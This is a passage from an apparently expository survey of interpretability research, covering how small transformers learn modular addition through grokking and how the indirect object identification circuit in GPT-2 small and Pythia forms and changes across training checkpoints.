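At the correct answer, $a+b-c$ is 113, which is a whole number of turns at any frequency, so every cosine equals 1. Relying on a single frequency would be risky because a wrong answer can score almost as high. At frequency 14, for example, the answer 25 has a cosine of 0.998, but frequency 35 cancels this out. The trained network doesn't weight its frequencies exactly equally, but the waves still fully reinforce each other only at the correct answer.

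### Evidence in the finished network

Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence for this algorithm, all from the final weights. The first was repeating patterns in the network's weights and activations. A Fourier transform breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. When they applied one to the embedding matrix, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible strength, and later parts of the network used five of those six. The attention weights and the neurons' activations also rose and fell in waves as the inputs changed. For example, one head had a frequency of 35 and one neuron a frequency of 42.

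Repeating patterns could be a side effect of something else, so the second line of evidence traced the computation through the weights. The matrix that converts neuron activations into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's overall size. Along each of these directions, the cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$ explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations. The network was therefore computing the angle of the sum where the algorithm required it.

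The third line of evidence came from individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Each of these neurons also fed into the output only at its own frequency.

Finally, the researchers ablated parts of the computation and measured the loss:

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
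| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Random guessing among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. The improvements in the third and fourth rows are tiny in absolute terms because the network was already nearly perfect. They matter because deleting everything outside the proposed algorithm should have raised the loss if the network had relied on anything else.

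Four more networks trained from different random seeds used the same algorithm, each with three or four key frequencies that varied by seed. By the deletion test, the claim that the finished network adds by rotation does not depend on checkpoints.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Boaz Barak and colleagues introduced the idea of a progress measure for this kind of hidden learning in 2022, when they proposed one for a different task on theoretical grounds. Nanda and colleagues instead derived two measures from their ablations, both of which they could compute at any checkpoint.

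Restricted loss tests how well the Fourier algorithm does by itself:

1. Run the checkpoint on every pair of inputs and record the logits.
2. Use a Fourier transform to rewrite the logits as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$.
3. Set every wave to zero except the constant term and the 20 terms that belong to the five key frequencies.
4. Calculate the loss from the logits that remain.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies and keeping everything else. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing the five key ones should raise the loss only slightly. But if the network has begun to calculate its answers to the training pairs instead of recalling them, removing those frequencies will raise the loss more.

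Computed over the whole run, the two measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually switched from recalling the answers for its training pairs to calculating them. Neither training loss nor test loss showed this change. The network still got most new pairs wrong because the memorised part of the computation interfered with the part that had learned to add. Weight decay then removed the memorised part during cleanup, and test loss dropped suddenly, near the end of a process that had been going on for about 8,000 epochs.

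Restricted loss provides evidence beyond timing because it involves an intervention. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the key frequencies from checkpoints before the jump, performance improved. A partly formed algorithm was already present, and the rest of the network was masking it.

Circuit formation and cleanup, the last two phases, overlap. Restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, and its curve bent at about the point where grokking began. The circuit was therefore still improving when test loss dropped, so that drop probably reflects both a better algorithm and less interference. In the four other runs, memorisation also ended at around epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied.

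*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, argues that calling such a jump a phase transition is meaningful only if some quantity tracks the internal mechanism as well as the accuracy. Restricted loss is such a quantity for modular addition. Olsson and colleagues used prefix-matching scores to track the abrupt formation of induction heads, but those scores also rose abruptly.

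Checkpoints are essential to the claim that the circuit formed gradually before accuracy improved, but they only corroborate the claim that weight decay drives the process. Networks trained without weight decay didn't grok, and neither did those trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights instead, but networks trained with moderate dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did. Comparing finished networks is enough to show those differences. Measurements during training also showed that excluded loss never rose without weight decay, which suggests that the circuit never formed, rather than that it formed and stayed hidden.

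### Why the measures look backwards

Because these measures depend on analysis of the finished network, researchers could not have used them during the training run. Nanda and colleagues could compute restricted loss at, say, epoch 5,000 only because they had already learned from the finished network which frequencies to keep. Frequencies from an earlier run would not have helped, since a network trained from another seed would probably use different ones.

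Nanda and colleagues also calculated excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and took the highest value, which gave broadly similar curves. This variant doesn't require the final key frequencies, but it still requires knowing that the solution will consist of a few strong frequencies, which they had also learned from finished networks.

Even a measure that anyone could compute during the run might not predict when the jump will come. Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general way to predict its timing. They also note that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that the measures apply only to small networks on one task. Barez and colleagues still regard grokking as the most complete demonstration of progress measures.

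### Other algorithms for the same sum

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that a small change in architecture can produce a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the method Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. When they held the attention weights constant across inputs, the network lost its easy way of multiplying and used another method, which they call the Pizza.

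The Pizza algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, halfway between the two angles, and the network works out the answer from its direction. This fails when the points are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The logits of the two algorithms reflect the difference:

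$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention and found that the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

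The progress measure restricted loss keeps only waves that match the Clock formula. The Pizza formula contains the same waves with an extra factor, which the measure would discard. A fall in restricted loss would therefore show that some circular method was forming, but not which one.

The Pizza network also contained a second set of circles that could have compensated for the weaknesses of the first. These extra circles contributed little to the finished network's answers, giving 16.7% accuracy by themselves, compared with 99.7% for the main circles. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training to compensate for the main ones and that weight decay later made them redundant. This hypothesis about training history is based on what remained in the finished network, and checkpoints from the run would be the obvious way to test it.

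*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the original analysis to other groups. A group is a set whose members combine in pairs according to certain rules. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, because doing two of them in a row gives another. Mathematicians can represent the members of a group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two members. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations, and their entries are the sines and cosines that Nanda and colleagues found.

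Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn such matrices for other groups too. Their main network, trained on the rearrangements of five objects, used two of the six available types of representation. Those two explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and discarding the rest cut test loss by 70%.

The general method recurred across groups and architectures, but the choice of representations and the order in which networks learned them varied with the random seed. Showing that the order varied requires measurements taken during training. The main network learned one of its representations around epoch 250 and the other around epoch 50,000. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the same principles apply to different networks but that one network's circuits are a poor guide to another's. The same caution applies to developmental timelines taken from a single run.

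### Why the general solution wins

The three phases describe how the network changed without fully explaining why it replaced a solution that already fitted the training data. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023), the explanation is competition between circuits. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

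where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay. Even a network that is always right can lower the first term by making its logits larger, which usually takes larger weights. Those raise the second term. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights, and weight decay favours efficient circuits.

On this account, grokking requires a general solution that is more efficient than memorising but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested whether these conditions were enough by simulating two competing lookup tables, and the simulation reproduced the delay in generalisation. The delay vanished when both tables learned at the same speed, and test loss never fell when the general table was less efficient.

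Varma and colleagues then predicted how the amount of training data would affect grokking. A memorising circuit needs more capacity for every extra training example, but a general rule doesn't, so there should be a critical dataset size above which the general rule is more efficient. If a network that has already grokked is trained further on a dataset well below this size, it should go back to memorising. If the dataset is close to the critical size, both circuits might survive and test accuracy might improve only partway. They observed both effects, which they named ungrokking and semi-grokking. In one example of semi-grokking, test accuracy ended at 83%.

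These predictions make the explanation much more convincing than one fitted to a single run. Ungrokking also requires little training history, since comparing the network before and after the extra training would reveal it. But showing that a semi-grokking network improved late requires measurements during the run. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) addresses how long the network takes to switch to the general solution, a question that circuit efficiency leaves open.

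### Measures that do not need the final solution

Several more recent measures are meant to detect hidden progress without first reverse-engineering the finished network. The local learning coefficient, which estimates the complexity of a solution, also doesn't require this step. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) presents general metrics that show progress on modular addition, group composition and other tasks without task-specific analysis. However, these metrics reveal less about the algorithm that is forming.

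*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses a measure that falls as a network's internal representation becomes concentrated in fewer directions. Before grokking, the measure fell as Fourier structure grew, with an average correlation of −0.82 over five seeds. But it also fell in a plain MLP that never grokked and had almost no Fourier structure. The measure could therefore show that a representation was becoming simpler, but not whether it was becoming useful for addition.

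*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) uses a measure that counts how many neurons share a dominant frequency or representation. This requires knowing the mathematical structure of the task but not the finished circuit. For multiplication modulo 59 and 97, the measure detected structure after memorisation and before generalisation in 35 of the 39 networks where the signal lasted. For multiplication modulo 113, it did so in only 12 of 20.

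An earlier version of Sivasankar's paper called this signal a cause of grokking and the earliest available predictor of it. The revised version withdraws both claims. The experiment meant to show causation changed weight decay without manipulating agreement between neurons. The time at which the signal appeared also correlated only weakly (0.18) with when a network grokked.

Sivasankar's results also raise a problem for every measure proposed as an early warning of grokking. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised its training set first, and on average memorisation preceded grokking by more than the new signal did. Anything that changes while a network is fitting its training data will come before grokking, whether or not it is connected to the general solution. This objection applies less to the restricted-loss result, because restricted loss measures the performance of the component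 that eventually solves the task.

The objection has more force against the measure in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026). Xu updates one copy of a network on a batch of training examples $A$ and then on a batch $B$, updates a second copy in the opposite order, and measures how far apart the two copies end up:

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

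The denominator adjusts for the sizes of the two updates. A high value means the order of learning matters, which indicates the loss surface around the network is strongly curved. The calculation needs only the current weights and some training data, so researchers can do it during a run.

Xu counts the signal as present when the value reaches at least ten times its early level and exceeds a fixed minimum. Twelve networks grokked on a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The signal appeared before grokking in 11 of them and never appeared in the twelfth. Xu had earlier found that the signal preceded grokking on modular arithmetic by 600 to 1,600 steps.

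The signal gives some advance warning of grokking but does not show when it will happen. On a task about nested brackets, one network gave the signal at step 1,000 and grokked at step 44,000, while another with the same settings gave it at step 13,500 and grokked at step 29,000. Xu reports that the lead time closely follows a power law in the grokking time. But the lead time is the grokking time minus the time of the signal, so when the signal comes very early, the two are almost equal and are bound to be related. Xu also reports that on modular arithmetic the measure rose 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked, well above the tenfold rise that is part of the criterion.

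In Xu's experiments on modular arithmetic, blocking the part of each update that lay outside the main direction of training prevented grokking, while increasing the curvature had no effect. This is some evidence that the blocked part plays a causal role in grokking, but blocking part of every update is a drastic change that might prevent grokking for other reasons.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, intervened more briefly. They restarted training from saved checkpoints, raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much earlier or later the network generalised. They did this from nearly 24,000 starting points in 70 runs, with ten sizes of change at each. Early in the plateau, the effects followed no consistent order. Later, but while test accuracy was still at chance, the more they raised weight decay,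 the sooner the network generalised, and the more they lowered it, the later.

The gradual progress seen in modular addition is not guaranteed on other tasks. In one of Lin and Wang's tasks, a network had to decide whether two numbers had the same parity. Their adapted version of restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did, but the orderly response to weight decay was in place about 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% test accuracy. The total size of the weights hardly changed during most of this plateau, whereas in modular addition it fell as the circuit formed. *ILDR* (2026) similarly describes weight size as a late indicator of grokking and proposes looking instead at how cleanly a network separates different answers internally.

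Lin and Wang chose runs with a long plateau and a sharp jump. Only 105 of the 1,000 runs they screened on the even-and-odd task qualified, and they analysed the first 30, so the 4,000-epoch lead may not be typical of that task. Their method requires knowing when the network generalised, with and without the change in weight decay, so researchers can draw the map of responses only after the training runs have generalised. They don't need to know the network's final algorithm.

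## The indirect object identification circuit

GPT-2 small, which was trained on ordinary text, can finish a sentence with the right person's name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how it does this from the final weights alone. Other researchers later studied the same task in models with public checkpoints. They found that the models go through a period of preferring the wrong name shortly before the algorithm forms, and that the algorithm stays much the same afterward.

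### The task

The text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The subject, "John", appears twice, so a simple rule is to find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's average logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, so it typically gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. It gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigned probability to other words.

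### Tracing the circuit backwards

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Ordinary patching can show that a head matters, but the head's effect may reach the output through any of the heads after it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect of one component on another along a direct route. To test whether head $h$ directly affects a later component $r$, they did the following:

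1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, holding every head at its original output except $h$, which gets its output from the altered sentence. The MLPs respond as usual.
3. Record the input that $r$ receives in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, giving $r$ the recorded input and letting everything after it respond. The fall in the logit difference measures the importance of the route from $h$ to $r$.

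Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They found three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name movers, that directly raised the logit difference. These heads mostly attended from the end of the sentence to "Mary", and they copied whatever name they attended to. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

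Next they looked for what made the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Path patching into the name movers' queries picked out four earlier heads, which they called S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the subject. These heads attend to the second "John" and pass on two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was approximately

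$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ works the same way for the name signal, with 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more. Reversing it alone brought the logit difference down from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John", whereas reversing the name signal alone left a difference of 1.77.

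The S-inhibition heads depend on heads that detect the repeated name. Some of these attend from the second "John" back to the first. Others are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John" and rely on previous-token heads to find it. Induction heads normally help predict that word, but here their output mainly indicates where the name occurred before.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

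| Class | Heads | Main behaviour in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy "John" to the position of the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
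| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues discovered the last class by accident. To check that they had found all the name movers, they ablated the three they knew about and expected the model to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had compensated.

### Tests the circuit passed and failed

A list of heads with plausible roles could still leave out much of the computation. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests that replace heads with their average outputs on sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps information about grammar. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ the same average when only the circuit $C$ is working normally.

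A faithful circuit should perform about as well as the full model. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. A simpler circuit with half as many heads, and no negative or backup name movers, had a gap of only 0.1, so faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete explanation.

Completeness is more demanding. The circuit should continue to match the model when both lose the same set of heads $K$, so this quantity should be small for every choice of $K$:

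$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

The simpler circuit failed when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, because the model had backups that the circuit lacked. The full circuit passed both checks. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, adding one head at a time, they found some that produced a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something the model can use. The damaging sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

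The third test, minimality, checks whether every head in the circuit contributes. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, so every head contributes, although some contributions are small.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that would make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. These results support the claim that the model relies on repetition, though the researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

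In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the circuit on the model's natural mistakes. With the rest of the model replaced by averages, the circuit's answer matched the model's on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On most of the sentences the model got wrong, the circuit gave the right answer. In a separate test set, restoring more heads at selected positions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and reduced agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit therefore explains GPT-2 small's correct answers well but not its errors.

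Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs working normally and did not explain what they contribute. However, the model could no longer do the task when the researchers ablated all the MLPs after the first layer.

None of this work used training history. Under the deletion test, checkpoints are unused for the claims about the heads' roles. The circuit fails on completeness and errors because it doesn't fully describe the finished model. More evidence from the final weights could fix these failures, and Zhang and colleagues partly fixed them this way.

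### Why some heads oppose the answer and others wait

It is not obvious why training would produce negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the right answer, or backup name mover heads, which seem to do little until other heads stop working. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads might help the model hedge, because confident mistakes raise the loss a great deal. They suggested that the backup heads might result from dropout, because training with it favors networks with spare components. They had no training experiments to test either idea.

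In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained much of what one of the negative heads does, again using only the final model. They studied it on ordinary text instead of sentences about Mary and John. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. When they removed everything the head did except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. In the naming task, the right answer is a word that earlier heads are copying, so this head lowers that word's score.

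This also accounts for part of the compensation that surprised Wang and colleagues. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less copying to suppress, so they stop lowering the score of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues found that this explained 39% of the compensation by later heads. They also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for this part of the effect. But the backup heads work by a different mechanism, and dropout might still explain them. Retraining GPT-2 small without dropout and ablating its name movers would test this. McDougall and colleagues say they do not know why language models form negative heads.

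It is also unclear why such a simple rule takes 26 heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the task. A model with one head split its prediction about evenly between the two names. A model with two heads in a single layer was always right. One head increased support for both names, and the other increased support for the right name and reduced it for the wrong one. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because the same components serve many tasks. That is plausible, but the tiny models also had a much easier job, with only six names and 60 possible sequences, all of which appeared in every training batch.

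### The circuit across 300 billion tokens

Researchers can't watch the original circuit form because GPT-2's training checkpoints aren't available, so Tigges and colleagues studied Pythia instead. They looked for circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters across all 300 billion tokens of training and measured the behaviour of models up to 12 billion parameters. Besides indirect object identification, they studied three simple tasks: choosing a later year, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

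Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the naming task fastest. The two largest models learned more slowly, following a curve more like that of the 160-million-parameter model. Name mover heads appeared between about 2 billion and 8 billion tokens into training, during or just before the rise in performance. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the time these heads take to form limits how quickly even a large model can learn the task.

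They also asked whether a model kept using the same algorithm after learning the task. They first worked out the circuit in the finished 160-million-parameter Pythia model, following the method of Wang and colleagues. The overall design was similar to GPT-2's, but in Pythia the copy-suppression heads helped, because they lowered the score of the repeated, wrong name. Copy suppression can evidently help or hurt on this task, depending on what the rest of the model is predicting.

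Tigges and colleagues turned the circuit into three ratios that they could calculate at any checkpoint. Each is the effect of the expected kind of head, measured by path patching, divided by the effect of all the heads that could have acted at that step:

| Step in the algorithm | Heads in the numerator | Effect measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the output | Name movers and copy-suppression heads | Logit difference |
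| Steering attention | S-inhibition heads | Name movers |
| Detecting repetition | Induction and duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads |

If a model switched to an unfamiliar method, unclassified heads would account for more of the effect and the ratios would fall. The ratios did not fall much in any model. The ratio for choosing the output stayed above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%. Tigges and colleagues tested every available checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model after its circuit had formed, and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. They left out the 70-million-parameter model because it never learned the task.

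The heads that filled these roles did change. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 (head 6 in layer 4, counting from zero) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists heads 8.2, 8.10, 9.4 and 10.7 as the name movers that Tigges and colleagues identified in this model. An analysis of the final weights would give no reason to think 4.6 had ever been one. Performance held up after 4.6 stopped being a name mover, perhaps because other heads compensated as the backup heads do in GPT-2, but Tigges and colleagues did not test this explanation.

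They measured turnover by dividing the number of components two circuits shared by the number that appeared in either. By this measure, circuits became more like the final one as training went on, with many components swapped along the way. Larger models generally had more stable circuits. They also had bigger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and average circuit size on the naming task.

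This result required checkpoints, because researchers can't tell from the final weights alone whether the algorithm was stable or its components changed during training. It also gives some reassurance about studies that used only one checkpoint. If the algorithm persists, a description of the finished model in terms of kinds of heads and how they connect should also apply to much of the training run. A list of particular heads is much less likely to be accurate for earlier checkpoints.

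The evidence comes from simple tasks that small models can do. Harder tasks may allow several algorithms, and a model might switch between them. All the circuits came from one family of models with a shared design and training set. Even within this family, the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found a similar turnover of heads in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models of about a billion parameters. The circuits it tracked reached about two-thirds of their final size within the first 1% or 2% of training. But the newly formed circuits shared only about a third of their heads with the final ones, and OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads later lost nearly all their induction behaviour. The paper concludes that researchers can discover circuits without the final model. Its figures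 support this for the general kind of circuit, but not for the specific heads in it.

### The period when Pythia prefers the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied how models behave before they can do the task. They measured how often a model scored the right name above the wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. Pythia's 160-million-parameter model started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, and then recovered to nearly 100%. The 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models did much the same.

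The model was improving overall during this time. Its loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. Someone tracking only the loss could not have known that performance on this task had got worse.

Dahiya and Blondin found the same pattern in all nine of the PolyPythias models they tested, which varied the random seed, the data order or the starting weights. All nine fell below 50%, to an average of 27.7%. The dip also occurred with new names, new templates and names two tokens long. However, it reflects a preference between two unlikely words. At the lowest point of the dip, the 160-million-parameter model gave the wrong name an average probability of 2.4% and the right one 1.2%, and in almost 99% of cases its top prediction was neither name.

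To find the cause, they replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name, in a few early layers, with its value from a sentence that had a different name there. This badly damaged the finished model's performance, as the account by Wang and colleagues would predict, lowering the logit difference from 3.79 to −0.33. At step 2,000, the same replacement raised the difference from −0.75 to 0.20, so information that the finished model uses to do the task was making the younger model worse at it.

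Replacing the activations with random numbers of the same overall size had almost exactly the same effects as replacing them with activations from the other sentence. The change must therefore have come from disrupting the original information, not from introducing a new name. Random replacements at the first mention, at the right name and at a neighbouring word also had large effects, but none of these reversed between step 2,000 and the end of training. The experiment shows where the reversal happens but not what the information is, because it replaces everything the model has stored at that position.

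### Copying comes before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin traced the wrong preference to heads that copy the repeated name. In the 160-million-parameter model, they used one set of sentences to select 21 heads and another to test them. When they replaced each head's output at the end of the sentence with its average output on sentences without a repeated name, the logit difference rose by 0.80. It rose by 0.29 and 0.38 in the two larger models.

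This shows that the heads were harmful at that stage, but not that they were copying. To test whether they were copying, Dahiya and Blondin changed only the information the heads read from the first mention of the repeated name, substituting the other name. The heads' support moved to the substituted name in all the models tested.

The choice of heads clearly mattered in the official 160-million-parameter model. None of 200 comparison sets, matched for where the heads attended and how strongly they wrote to the output, had nearly as large an effect. The evidence is weaker in another model of the same size, which Dahiya and Blondin trained with more frequent checkpoints, because the best comparison set there had almost as large an effect as the selected heads.

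The finished models also have heads that lower the score of the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin found the most important one in each model and traced it back through training. In the 160-million-parameter model, this head gave the second mention less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000, 85% by step 3,000, when accuracy was recovering, and 93% by the end of training. The copying therefore developed before the head that counteracts it.

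Timing alone would leave open whether the suppressing head had much to do with the recovery. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin took the head's final parameters and put them into the same head at the checkpoint where accuracy was lowest, leaving every other parameter as it was:

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step with lowest accuracy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy at that step | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
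| Accuracy after the transplant | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Logit difference at that step | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Logit difference after the transplant | 0.85 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
| Logit difference at the end of training | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Share of the eventual improvement recovered | 35% | 68% | 41% |

Transplanting one head was enough to make each model prefer the right name in most sentences. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead recovered at most 11% of the improvement. Multiplying the head's early output by 16 left accuracy below 50%, so the head had to learn a different computation, not just a stronger version of its early one.

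The transplant is stronger evidence than a match in timing because it tests what the head's later parameters do in the earlier model. But it doesn't show that the head was the only cause of the recovery or was necessary for it. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding the eight heads that most strongly supported the right name raised the recovered share from 68% to 88%. When Dahiya and Blondin disabled the suppressing head in the finished 160-million-parameter model, accuracy was still 78%.

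All these findings depend on checkpoints saved during training. A finished Pythia model predicts the right name almost every time, and its answers don't show that it was once more likely to predict the wrong one.

The same order of events occurred in two of Stanford's GPT-2 runs. At step 1,500, information about repetition was already harmful, but disabling the head that later did the suppressing, a different one in each run, made almost no difference. This is the closest available evidence on how the circuit in OpenAI's GPT-2 small might have formed. However, the full account of copying and suppression rests on the three Pythia models. In OLMo-1B, Dahiya and Blondin established only that the effect of patching the second mention reversed, and the early effect was very small. They found no reversal on subject-verb agreement.

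Why copying comes first is an open question. Experiments by Dahiya and Blondin suggest that the training data play a part. They trained small models on ordinary text mixed with sentences from the naming task, then tested them on unfamiliar names. When the task made up 5% or 15% of the sequences, accuracy dipped below 50% and then recovered to about 90%. At 30% they saw no dip, though a very brief one could have occurred before their first measurement. Models trained without task sentences never learned the rule. These results show that the frequency of task examples can affect the dip. They don't show that frequency explains the dip in Pythia, whose training data nobody altered in this way.

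### How the algorithm can be both stable and late

Tigges and colleagues calculated their ratios only at checkpoints where every type of head in the circuit had already appeared. They regard circuits from earlier checkpoints, where the model does the task badly, as generally not meaningful. Dahiya and Blondin studied that earlier period and found a specific cause for the bad performance. The two findings are compatible, since an algorithm can last from its formation to the end of training even if a different arrangement came before it.

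The two accounts overlap. Each Pythia training step covers 2.1 million tokens, so step 2,000 comes at 4.2 billion tokens, within the period when Tigges and colleagues saw name movers appear. Head 4.6, their example of a temporary name mover, is also one of the 21 heads that Dahiya and Blondin found promoting the wrong name. Both descriptions can be right, because the test for a name mover is whether a head would copy a name it attended to, and a head can pass while attending to the wrong name.

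Two of the name movers in the finished model, 8.2 and 10.7, were also in the early set of 21. Dahiya and Blondin report that this set as a whole eventually became helpful in the official 160-million-parameter model. One possible explanation is that some heads first learned to copy names, then began to copy the right one only when S-inhibition heads could steer them. Nobody has tested this by blocking the S-inhibition heads while a model trains.

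Tigges and colleagues inferred that name movers are probably responsible for the rise in performance, since they appear as it happens or just before. Dahiya and Blondin's findings weaken that inference. They showed that heads copying names were already active while performance was below chance, and that supplying a suppressing head was enough to reverse much of the error. Name movers may well be necessary for the finished ability without having caused it to appear when it did.

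### Other runs and fine-tuning

An algorithm that is stable within one training run may still look different in another. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia design that differed only in random seed. They looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. To test a set, they replaced its outputs at the end of the sentence with outputs from a sentence that has a different answer, and checked whether the model switched to that answer at least 90% of the time. One run needed a single head and another needed five, though their accuracies were 99% and 97%. Similar performance is therefore weak evidence that two models have circuits of the same size.

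Further training can also change the circuit. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences from the naming task and examined it after different numbers of epochs, from 1 to 100. The logit difference rose to 6.3 after one epoch and 26.8 after 100. The existing heads became stronger, and more heads took on the existing roles, including a backup name mover that began to act as a regular one. They found no new mechanism.

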